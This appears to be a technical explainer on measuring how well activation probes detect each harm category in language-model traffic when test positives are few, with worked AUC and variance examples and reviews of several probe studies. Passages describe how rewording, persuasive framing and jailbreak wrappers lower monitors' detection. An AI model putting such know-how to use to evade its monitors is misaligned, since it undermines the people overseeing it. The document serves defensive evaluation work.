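# Estimating How Well Activation Monitors Detect Each Kind of Harm from Very Few Positive Examples

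## Activation monitors, harm categories and the AUC

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a large language model and scores them for signs of harm. AI companies use these monitors, also known as probes, to catch people who try to misuse a model, for instance to break into computers or make a weapon. Testers measure how well a monitor works by running it on examples already labelled harmful (positives) or harmless (negatives). They often report results separately for each harm category, a class of harmful content or conduct in a policy or test set, such as fraud or self-harm. Some categories have a hundred or more positives, while others have only a handful. Many of the statistical tools for judging how far to trust a score based on so few positives come from medicine, where researchers have long had to evaluate diagnostic tests on small groups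 of patients.

### What a monitor takes in and puts out

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation monitor takes these numbers as input instead of the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe to turn the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer open-weight model from Meta, into one score between 0 and 1.

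The plainest kind of probe is linear. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, give logistic regression on a single layer's activations as the baseline approach, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write out a version that averages over the tokens:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j + b\right)$$

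Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Other designs use the highest token score instead of the average, or learn which tokens to weight most. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that updates its score at every token, so it can raise an alarm partway through a request.

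The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that processes the first model's inputs and outputs. Processing all of that text again takes a lot of compute. Much of the appeal of probes is that they use activations the monitored model has to compute anyway, so obtaining them takes no extra compute. Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models.

A monitor's score triggers action only when it exceeds a chosen alarm threshold. The system around the monitor may then block the reply or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate check.

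### Why testers split the results by category

One monitor may have to catch very different requests, which a developer may want to treat differently. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to its Fable 5 model into four categories, which IT Brief New Zealand lists as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, each with its own response from the safeguards. The company also uses another kind of monitor, in which the model assesses its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that each assessment records the kind of harm a conversation involves and the priority it should have for human review. Anyone who acts on such a record needs to know how well the monitor detects that kind of harm.

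Categories also differ in difficulty. Kramár and colleagues studied cyber misuse by itself partly because harmful cyber prompts closely resemble network defenders' everyday questions. Anthropic aimed its activation probes at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* calls cyber the harder of the two domains. A monitor's score in one of these domains is therefore not a reliable guide to its score in the other.

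### From scores to the AUC

Suppose a monitor gives three positives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five negatives scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For any alarm threshold the tester chooses, recall is the share of positives that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that do.

| Alarm threshold | Positives above it | Recall | Negatives above it | False-alarm rate |
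|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. If we plot recall (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at each threshold and join the points with straight lines, we get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory. The AUC is the area under this curve, which we can split into three strips in this example. Between false-alarm rates of 0 and 0.2, the curve has height 0.33, which gives an area of 0.067. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it climbs from 0.67 to 1, which gives 0.167. From 0.4 to 1, it stays at 1, which gives 0.6. The total is 0.833.

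The AUC can also be calculated by comparing pairs, which makes its meaning clearer. Pairing each of the three positives with each of the five negatives gives 15 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the positive ranks higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative ranks higher. The positive at 0.9 ranks above all five negatives, so its pairs total 5. The positive at 0.7 ranks below only the negative at 0.8, so its pairs total 4. The positive at 0.4 ranks below the negative at 0.8, ties with the one at 0.4 and ranks above the other three, so its pairs total 3½. The AUC is the combined total divided by the number of pairs, which is 12½/15, or 0.833 again.

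Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. This is true whatever the distributions of the positive and negative scores. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUC of 1.

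The AUC can also be computed one positive at a time. The three positives outrank 100%, 80% and 70% of the negatives, again counting ties as half. These shares are the positives' placement values, and the AUC is their mean. An AUC from three positives is therefore an average of three numbers, however many negatives there are.

Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it can be high even when recall at a strict threshold is poor. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test sets it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

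### The share of positives and their number

Harmful requests are a tiny minority of live traffic, but their rarity does not distort the AUC. If each of the five negatives is replaced with ten copies, there are 50 negatives and 150 pairs. The positives score 125 points, so the AUC is still 0.833. However, the share of alarms that are correct falls. At a threshold of 0.50, the original set produced two correct alarms and one false one, while the enlarged set produces two correct and ten false.

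Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested whether the AUC depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. They simulated three classifiers of different skill, gave each 10,000 examples at each ratio (1:1, 1:9 and 1:99), and repeated this 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC stayed the same at all three ratios. The share of flags that are correct does depend on the ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, estimates that with an AUC of about 0.70, a "high-risk" flag is right about 70% of the time when half the people go on to offend, and about 10% of the time when 3% do.

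The result assumes that the score distributions stay fixed, since Richardson and colleagues drew the scores from the same distributions every time and varied only the proportions. If a tester replaces small talk among the negatives with legitimate questions from security engineers, the AUC for cyber misuse will probably fall, because the new negatives are harder to distinguish from misuse.

A stable median also doesn't mean that a single estimate is reliable. Even at a ratio of 1:99, each simulated data set still had 100 positives. With only five, the estimate would centre on about the same value but vary much more between samples.

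The standard error of an AUC estimate is the standard deviation the estimate would have over repeated samples of the same size. Hanley and McNeil give an example in which one reader rated the brain scans of 109 patients, 51 abnormal and 58 normal. The reader's ratings scored 2,642 points from 2,958 pairs, an AUC of 0.893, with a standard error of 0.032. A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true AUC, the value one would get from an unlimited supply of scans of the same kind. The most common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.83 to 0.96.

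A method for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Coverage is the percentage that actually do. Measuring it requires knowing the true value, which in practice means using simulation. With few positives, coverage may be well below 95%.

Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, ran such a simulation on health records, using models that predict suicide attempts. They varied the rate of attempts from about 0.5% to 1.8% and the data set from 5,000 to a million visits, and repeated each setting 2,500 times. The bias of the AUC and the coverage of its standard confidence intervals depended on the number of attempts in the data, and hardly on the rate once that number was large enough. At about 1,000 attempts, the bias was close to zero and the coverage was close to 95%.

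That figure of 1,000 does not carry over directly to monitors. Minus and colleagues used cross-validation, in which the same cases take turns at training the model and testing it, so some of the trouble at small numbers came from models that had learned badly. Their logistic regression did poorly when it had more predictors than attempts to learn from. Someone testing a finished monitor only has to measure how well it performs. But the main finding still applies, that the number of positives is what matters and that having many negatives cannot make up for having too few positives.

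### Why some categories have few positives

Some kinds of harm are very rare in traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search for harmful biological content in which a Claude model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people are paid to attack the system. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had a harmful use as well as a harmless one. Contractors are not a representative sample of the public, and nobody read the transcripts that the model didn't flag. Still, a tester looking for natural positives for biological harm would have found almost none in these chats.

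Testers can write the positive examples themselves, which works tolerably well for fraud or harassment. For other categories, doing so is expensive, dangerous or illegal. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* reports on an auditing procedure for child sexual abuse material, announced in July 2026, that tests generative models' capabilities without producing any illegal output. This is a sensible way to audit a model, but it provides no positives for testing a monitor.

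Labels are also a bottleneck. It takes a biologist to judge whether a laboratory protocol would help someone grow a pathogen. In cyber security, the same network scan may be routine maintenance or the start of a break-in, depending on who runs it and why. Alfano and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed series of policy questions about each passage, and they left the passage unlabelled when the model's uncertainty allowed either answer. This keeps the labels cleaner but removes borderline cases from a test set.

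### Few positives for training, few for testing

Positive examples can be scarce when training a probe or when testing it, and the literature on probes has mostly dealt with training. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) considered a future in which models misbehave so rarely, or hide it so well, that developers have only a few confirmed cases to learn from. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from as few as one positive example and found that adding many negatives helped. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. McKenzie and colleagues also found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe will be used, half of them positive, improved it noticeably.

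The "handful" in Tyagi and Heimersheim's title refers to training examples. They tested every probe on a separate set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, which was possible because spam is plentiful. A large test set will show whether a probe is good even if it was trained on only three positives, but three test positives are barely enough to distinguish a good probe from a bad one, even if it was trained on a million examples. More training data, a better architecture or a larger model may raise the true AUC, but they don't make the measurement more precise. From here on, the monitor is fixed and the problem is having few test positives.

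### Eight categories

The calculations use an invented data set of 1,000 benign negatives, shared by all categories, and 350 positives in eight categories. One monitor gives each example a single harm score.

| Harm category | Positives | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 | 0.93 |
| Cyber misuse | 80 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 0.95 |
| Harassment | 45 | 0.88 |
| Weapons | 20 | 0.84 |
| Drugs | 12 | 0.97 |
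| Trafficking | 8 | 0.79 |
| Biological | 5 | 1.00 |

Pooling all 350 positives gives an AUC of 0.916, which is the average of the eight categories' AUCs weighted by their number of positives. This pooled estimate is steady, but the small categories barely affect it. If the monitor did no better than chance on trafficking, with an AUC of 0.50, the pooled AUC would fall only to 0.910, so judging performance on trafficking requires looking at its own row.

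The rows rank biological harm first and trafficking last, but there are too few positives to establish which category the monitor covers best or worst. The biological positives scored above the negatives in all 5,000 pairs, but those pairs include only five positives. A sixth that landed in the middle of the negatives, with a placement value of 0.5, would lower the AUC from 1.00 to 0.92, behind drugs, self-harm and fraud. The same addition would lower fraud's AUC only from 0.930 to 0.926. Three more trafficking positives that outranked every negative would raise that category's AUC to 0.85 and leave weapons last.

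## What published category scores are computed from

The invented data set lists each category's AUC with the number of positives used to compute it. Published studies of monitors rarely report the two together, and the count alone would not be enough to interpret a score. The AUC for cyber misuse, for example, also depends on which harmless examples the tester compared with the harmful ones and how the harmful ones got into the test set.

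### The numbers behind the scores

The smallest categories come from a medical study. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to tell hazardous patient cases from benign ones. A physician wrote 132 of the hazards, in 18 categories. The largest category, prescription adherence, has 16 cases. Fifteen categories have ten or fewer, and suicide risk, cardiac emergency and poisoning by over-the-counter drugs have two each. The best probe has an AUC of 0.982 (95% interval 0.968 to 0.993), but this figure pools all the categories.

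Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests in ten categories, with seven of each per category. The AUCs are computed from the full set of requests and have intervals. The only per-category figure in the main results is the false-alarm rate in each model's worst category. For four of the five models that rate is 100%, so the probe blocked all seven harmless requests in at least one category. A different result on one request would change the rate by 14 percentage points. Schwarz reports the denominator but no interval, because the rate is the largest of ten from small groups and an interval for a single group would not suit it.

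Kramár and colleagues report error rates at a fixed threshold for five kinds of attack and four kinds of benign data. They show error bars only for the overall error. Their list of data sets includes 320 multi-turn attacks and 1,718 long-context attacks for testing, but the error rates appear to be computed from fewer. All 16 error rates for multi-turn attacks are multiples of 1/259, and all but one of those for long-context attacks are multiples of 1/231. Kramár and colleagues removed most of the long-context prompts because they matched training data. The false-alarm rates on benign multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61. Two versions of a probe designed by the coding agent AlphaEvolve have false-alarm rates of 1.64% and 6.56% on these conversations, which correspond to one and four false alarms out of 61.

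Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report more detail in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They tested probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They give an interval for every AUC on their main test sets, which they obtained by recomputing the AUC on random resamples of the test data. Their smallest set, AI Liar, has 27 deceptive and 27 honest examples. Because 54 examples seemed too few, they added another set, Roleplaying, with 371 of each.

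Other studies have plenty of data. Alfano and colleagues tested their cyber probe on 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless passages from 6,282 conversations. But only 29 of the synthetic conversations are long enough to test the probe after 128,000 tokens of earlier text, and Alfano and colleagues call the resulting estimate imprecise. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) divides its harmful test prompts by type of rewording and has at least 300 of each type.

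*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) comes closest to a table of AUCs by harm category. Its charts plot the AUC of linear probes for each subcategory of harm at each layer of the model. The mean AUC is about 0.97, and none is below 0.94 outside layer 2. According to the captions, the AUC does not vary significantly between subcategories, but they give no counts or intervals. A reader cannot tell from the charts alone whether the subcategories are equally easy to detect or the samples were too small to reveal a difference.

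| Study | Divided by | Examples behind each part | Metric for each part | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Medical hazard | 2 to 16 positives | None (pooled AUC only) | For the pooled AUC |
| Schwarz | Request category | 7 positives, 7 negatives | Worst false-alarm rate | No |
| Kramár and colleagues | Attack or traffic type | From 61 (inferred) to thousands | Error rate at one threshold | No |
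| Bajwa and Poesio | Behaviour | 54 to 2,984 in all | AUC | Yes |
| Mishra and colleagues | Type of rewording | 300 to 750 positives | Fall in AUC | Yes |
| Alfano and colleagues | Source, role, length | Mostly thousands | Recall, partial AUC | Yes |
| *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* | Harm subcategory | Not in the captions | AUC | Not in the captions |

None of the seven studies reports an AUC for a category known to have fewer than ten positives. Seven studies are too few to prove that reporting such AUCs is rare, but they don't support the claim that it is common. Testers who had very small categories either pooled them or reported a simple rate instead. A more common problem is that readers can't match a score to its number of positives.

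### The choice of negatives

A tester with 80 cyber-misuse positives can choose between several sets of negatives. The AUC measures how well the monitor picks cyber misuse out of ordinary traffic if the negatives are general benign text, such as chat and coding requests. Using harmless security questions instead measures whether the monitor can distinguish misuse from legitimate security requests.

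The positives of the other seven categories can also serve as negatives, and the AUC then measures whether the score is specific to cyber misuse. A monitor with a single harm score should do badly at this. If it gave every harmful request the same score, above that of any benign text, its AUC would be 1 against benign text but 0.5 against the other categories, because every pair would be tied. This comparison suits a monitor with separate scores for separate harms, such as one used to decide whether a biologist or a security engineer should read a conversation.

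Most real sets of negatives are mixtures. The AUC against a mixture is the average of the AUCs against each kind of negative, weighted by their shares:

$$A = \sum_k q_k A_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of negatives of kind $k$, and $A_k$ is the AUC against that kind alone. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 negatives in the invented data set are small talk and coding requests, that 100 are questions from security engineers, and that the monitor's AUC on cyber positives is 0.95 against the 900 and 0.55 against the 100. The overall AUC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91, the figure in the table of eight categories. The monitor would do little better than guessing on the requests that are hardest to judge, but the overall AUC would not show this. If half the negatives were security questions, the overall AUC for the same monitor and positives would be 0.75.

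Negatives can also differ from positives in ways that have nothing to do with harm. Of Basu and colleagues' 144 hazards, a physician wrote 132, and the other 12 come from real messages by patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The 256 benign cases lean the other way, with 68 from the physician and 188 from real messages. Imagine a classifier that knows no medicine and only recognises the physician's style, giving a score of 1 to written cases and 0 to real messages. Its recall would be 132/144 and its false-alarm rate 68/256, and for a classifier with only two scores the AUC is half of one plus the difference:

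$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{132}{144} - \tfrac{68}{256}\right) = 0.83$$

The real probe's AUC of 0.982 is well above this, so the probe must detect more than the source of the text. But the pooled AUC cannot show how much of its performance comes from detecting hazards. An AUC computed within the physician's own cases, 132 against 68, would be a cleaner test.

A single label may also cover two quite different comparisons. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the best deception probe on AI Liar had an AUC of 0.992, while the best on Roleplaying had 0.706. In AI Liar, the deceptive example and its honest partner contain the same question and the same answer, word for word, and only the background in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) makes one of the answers a lie. In Roleplaying, the background is the same and the answers differ. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar was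 easier because their training pairs also differed only in the system prompt. On the two sets combined, the best AUC was 0.722, which describes neither task well. It is close to the Roleplaying result because Roleplaying supplies 742 of the 796 examples.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz built a test using a difficult kind of negative, a legitimate request on the same topic as a harmful one. Language models wrote candidate pairs of requests that had to share a topic and a similar form but ask for different actions. For example, a request to adapt a malicious program for an attack uses much the same vocabulary as a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz read and labelled every candidate and kept the pairs that met the criteria. The main set has 70 pairs, and three other sets bring the total to 450.

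The probes did not learn from these pairs. For each of five open-weight models, Schwarz took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and 100 from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Subtracting the average activations of the harmless requests from those of the harmful ones gives a direction $v$, scaled to length one. A new request with activations $z$ then gets the score

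$$s = v \cdot z$$

Schwarz used another 200 requests from the same two collections to pick the layer and to set an alarm threshold that should catch about 95% of harmful requests. With all of this fixed, Schwarz ran two tests. The first, broad test compared 320 further AdvBench requests with 250 prompts from the XSTest benchmark that sound dangerous but are harmless. The second used the 70 pairs.

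| Model | AUC, broad test | AUC, 70 pairs | 95% interval, 70 pairs | Harmful request above its own partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.648–0.761 | 58 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.697–0.810 | 62 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.757–0.868 | 65 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.764–0.873 | 65 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.806–0.912 | 65 of 70 |

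The AUC fell by between 0.14 and 0.30. Seventy pairs are enough to show that it fell for all five models, since the interval for the smallest fall runs from 0.086 to 0.191. But most of the intervals for neighbouring rows overlap heavily, so ranking the models with any confidence would take more pairs.

In most pairs, the harmful request still scored above its harmless partner. The AUC is lower because it compares each harmful request with all 70 harmless ones, and some topics can raise the scores of all requests about them. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.3 in another pair on a milder topic. Both harmful requests outrank their partners, but the harmful 0.5 ranks below the harmless 0.7, so the AUC is 3/4. A deployed monitor applies one threshold to all requests and can't compare each one with a partner, so the AUC is more relevant than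 the within-pair result.

The thresholds transferred badly. Depending on the model, they caught 66 to 70 of the 70 harmful requests but also blocked 48 to 69 of their harmless partners. On XSTest, the same thresholds had blocked at most 3 of 250 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. Such prompts were therefore a poor stand-in for legitimate work on dangerous topics.

When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, for three of the models, their AUC on held-out pairs was between 0.980 and 0.995. The fall therefore does not mean that the activations lack the information. Two classifiers trained only on the words of the broad training data fell further, from about 0.98 to 0.535 and 0.567, so the problem is not specific to activations. Training data from the right domain seems to explain much of the difference. Alfano and colleagues' probe, trained on over a million labelled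 passages of agents' conversations, reached an AUC of 0.962 on 1,000 harmful cyber requests against 750 harmless security requests, although these are not matched pairs.

The pairs are limited because they are all synthetic and labeled by what each request asks for, since neither Schwarz nor the probe had information about who was asking or with what authority. On the three other sets of pairs, which Schwarz kept separate, the AUC fell by 0.165 to 0.344, so the result doesn't depend on one batch of 70.

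### Reworded requests

Schwarz's harmful and harmless requests differ in what they ask for. Mishra and colleagues used existing requests, reworded so that the meaning stayed the same but the wording suggested the wrong class. Of their 1,712 harmful prompts, 662 use slang, dialect, technical terms, misspellings or the form of a question. Another 750 add a persuasive justification, and 300 are inside jailbreaks, wrappers meant to trick a model into complying. Of their 536 harmless prompts, 300 are in the same kind of jailbreak wrapper, and 236 are everyday instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal.

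On 600 held-out examples of the kind used in training, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998. AUCs were much lower on the reworded prompts. One monitor, Latent Guard, scores a request by how much closer its activations are to those of the average harmful request than to those of the average harmless one. Across 15 models, its AUC at the end of the user's request ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, with a median of 0.62. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.75, higher than Latent Guard's in every model. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class had a median AUC of 0.809, about the same as a classifier that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text and no activations from the monitored model (0.794).

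An AUC on this set mixes two effects, since the harmful prompts look milder than usual and the harmless ones look worse. To isolate the first, Mishra and colleagues measured how much the AUC against ordinary harmless examples changed when they replaced the original harmful requests with reworded versions. Surface changes such as slang lowered Latent Guard's AUC by 0.08 when it had 100 training examples per class, but by only 0.02 when it had 2,000. Persuasive framing lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and extra training data did not prevent this drop. Linear probes with 2,000 examples per class did overcome the framing. A single AUC for "reworded attacks" would hide these differences, even though each type of rewording has hundreds of prompts.

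The choice of harmless prompts also affected the alarm threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it using only the everyday instructions with alarming words, the linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers. The models refused about 4% of those.

With 600 examples, a 95% interval around an AUC of 0.998 is narrow, and 0.62 lies far outside it. The interval is valid, but only for prompts of the same kind as those examples, and the reworded prompts are of a different kind.

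### How positives reach the test set

Language models wrote Schwarz's pairs, and Kramár and colleagues also generated their multi-turn attacks synthetically. Synthetic positives can share a pattern that real misuse lacks. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, a professor states a belief and the assistant repeats or corrects it in fixed wording, so the word that shows whether the assistant is being sycophantic comes near the end. This template may explain why a probe that used only the last token did best on these examples, with an AUC of 0.879 on a held-out set about arithmetic. Last-token probes did worst when Bajwa and Poesio looked for high-stakes situations in real conversations.

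Positives from red teaming depend on what the attacker tried and managed to achieve. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by an automated red-teaming agent that had already succeeded against their model. With the probe in place, the estimated share of attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the agent had no feedback from the probe when it attacked the model, so this result is little evidence of how well the probe would detect attackers who adapt. Even within cyber misuse, the probe did worse on conversations from deployment than on those from the synthetic campaign at the same thresholds.

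Testing on real traffic may help, but someone first has to find the positives in it. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, observe that a conversation often reaches a human reviewer because of a complaint, a flag or something that caught the reviewer's attention. In the extreme case, a monitor is tested only on conversations it flagged itself. Every positive in the test set then scores above the threshold and the harmful requests the monitor missed are absent, so measured recall is 100% by construction.

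Milder selection also shifts the estimated AUC. Suppose that half of all trafficking requests are blatant, with a mean placement value of 0.95, and half are disguised, with a mean of 0.63. The true AUC is 0.79. If a blatant request is twice as likely as a disguised one to reach the reviewers, two thirds of the positives in the test set will be blatant, and the estimated AUC will centre on 0.84. With eight positives, the interval would be so wide that it would probably still contain 0.79, but with 800 it would be narrow and would almost certainly exclude the true value.

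No method of computing the interval corrects for this, because every sample collected in the same way would contain too many blatant requests. The interval's width is usually calculated from the spread of scores in the sample, which does not include the requests that never reached a reviewer.

### More labels, worse coverage

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem on PRISM, a public data set in which people chatted with language models and rated all 68,371 responses from 1 to 100. PRISM has no harm labels, but its complete ratings allowed them to compute the true average rating for each of 63 groups and check their estimates against it.

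The participants also chose which response to continue from. On average, they rated the chosen responses 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1. In the experiment, each chosen response was 0.54 times as likely as a rejected one to enter the sample. Kawano and colleagues drew 100 such samples at each size and computed averages and 95% intervals as if they had sampled at random.

Suppose 40% of the responses were chosen ones. The true average would be 0.4 × 81.7 + 0.6 × 54.1 = 65.1. In the biased sample, the share of chosen responses would drop to about 26%, and the average would centre on 61.4. Labelling more responses at the same unequal rates would narrow the estimate's spread around 61.4.

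Kawano and colleagues found this pattern. The bias persisted as the number of labels grew, while the coverage of the intervals fell well below 95%. Coverage had been higher in small samples because their intervals were wide. This happened even though the selection was not severe. When 5% of responses had labels, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03 in size, and the bias was comparable to that of a typical online survey whose respondents volunteer. The experiment concerned average satisfaction, but the same reasoning applies to an AUC because it is an average of placement values.

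Having a language model predict the missing ratings would not fix the estimate. A tester can use the labelled responses to correct the predictions' average error, but here the labelled responses are the skewed sample. The scores from the language model that Kawano and colleagues used as a judge also reflected little of the difference that drove the selection. They differed by about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the participants' ratings differed by about 28.

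Kawano and colleagues recommend probability sampling, in which every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances can differ. For example, a company could send reviewers every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the rest, then count each positive from the unflagged group 100 times to account for the positives nobody reviewed. Without known chances, a tester has to assume something about how the positives were selected and cannot confirm that assumption from the labels alone.

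Testers have to review many conversations to find examples of a rare harm. If one conversation in 10,000 involves trafficking, a tester sampling at random would have to review 80,000 conversations, on average, to find eight positives. Sampling flagged conversations more heavily finds positives faster. But if the tester reviews every flagged conversation and only 1% of the unflagged ones, each unflagged positive counts as much as 100 flagged ones, and the estimate can change sharply depending on whether the sample includes one.

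## Why the number of positives sets the error

Sampling positives at random removes the bias that complaints and flags introduce, but the AUC still varies from sample to sample. A formula for the size of this variation shows why many negatives cannot make up for having few positives.

### The weight of one positive

Let $V_i$ be the placement value of positive $i$, the share of negatives it outranks. With $n$ positives, the estimated AUC is

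$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i$$

so each positive has a weight of $1/n$. If one of ten positives falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom, its placement value goes from 1 to 0 and the AUC drops by 0.1. In the invented data set, a negative that moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers the AUC by just 0.001, because there are 1,000 of them.

The eight trafficking positives have an AUC of 0.79, so their placement values add up to 6.32. If one of the eight ranks below every negative, its placement value is 0 and the other seven average 0.90. A tester who hadn't collected that request would have reported an AUC of 0.90 instead of 0.79.

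### Pairs that share a positive

The five biological positives form 5,000 pairs with the negatives, but these pairs are not independent. Each positive appears in 1,000 of them, so one disguised request with a low score can make most of its 1,000 comparisons wrong. Treating the pairs as independent would give the estimated AUC the variance of an ordinary proportion, $A(1-A)/5{,}000$, where $A$ is the true AUC. At a true AUC of 0.90, the standard error would then be 0.004, which is too small.

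Hanley and McNeil give a variance that allows for this overlap. With $m$ negatives, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)=\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(m-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{nm}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outrank the same randomly chosen negative. $Q_2$ is the probability that one randomly chosen positive outranks two randomly chosen negatives. Both would equal $A^2$ if the two comparisons were independent, but the comparisons share an example. $Q_2$ is larger than $A^2$ because some positives are easier to detect than others. A request that outranks one negative is probably blatant, so it will probably outrank another. $Q_1$ is larger than $A^2$ when some negatives are harder to outrank than others.

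*An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) derives the multipliers by counting pairs. Each pair shares its positive with $m-1$ other pairs and its negative with $n-1$ others, and two pairs with no example in common add nothing to the variance. For biological harm, each pair shares its positive with 999 others and its negative with only four, so $Q_2$ matters far more than $Q_1$. The difference $Q_2-A^2$ is also the variance of the positives' placement values when they are measured against an unlimited supply of negatives.

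To put numbers into the formula before seeing any data, Hanley and McNeil assumed that the positives' and negatives' scores both follow exponential distributions. Both probabilities then depend only on the AUC:

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

At an AUC of 0.90, $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853 and $A^2$ is 0.81. With five positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.092, about 22 times what it would be if the 5,000 positive-negative pairs were independent. These pairs therefore estimate the AUC about as precisely as 11 independent pairs would.

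### Estimating the spread from the data

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, estimate the same variance without assuming any shape for the score distributions. Their method also gives each negative a value, $W_j$, the share of positives that outrank it. The variance estimate is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat A)=\frac{S_V^2}{n}+\frac{S_W^2}{m}$$

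where $S_V^2$ and $S_W^2$ are the sample variances of the two sets of values (the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by one less than the number of values).

In the small example with three positives and five negatives, the positives' placement values are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, with a sample variance of 0.0233. The negatives' values are 0.33, 0.83, 1, 1 and 1, with a sample variance of 0.0833. The variance of the AUC is therefore 0.0233/3 + 0.0833/5 = 0.0244, and the standard error is 0.156. Because there are so few negatives, they account for about two thirds of the variance. A thousand negatives with the same spread would bring the standard error down to 0.089, but no number of negatives could bring it below 0.088, because the positives' part of the variance, 0.0233/3, would not change.

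Another common method, the jackknife, leaves out one example at a time and recomputes the AUC. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) shows that its results are directly linked to the placement values. For the positives, the link takes one line of algebra. If $\hat A_{-i}$ is the AUC without positive $i$, then

$$n\hat A-(n-1)\hat A_{-i}=V_i$$

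A tester can therefore find out how much the result depends on any one positive by looking at its placement value.

### What more negatives can do

As the number of negatives grows, every part of the Hanley–McNeil variance shrinks towards zero except the one that comes from the spread of the positives:

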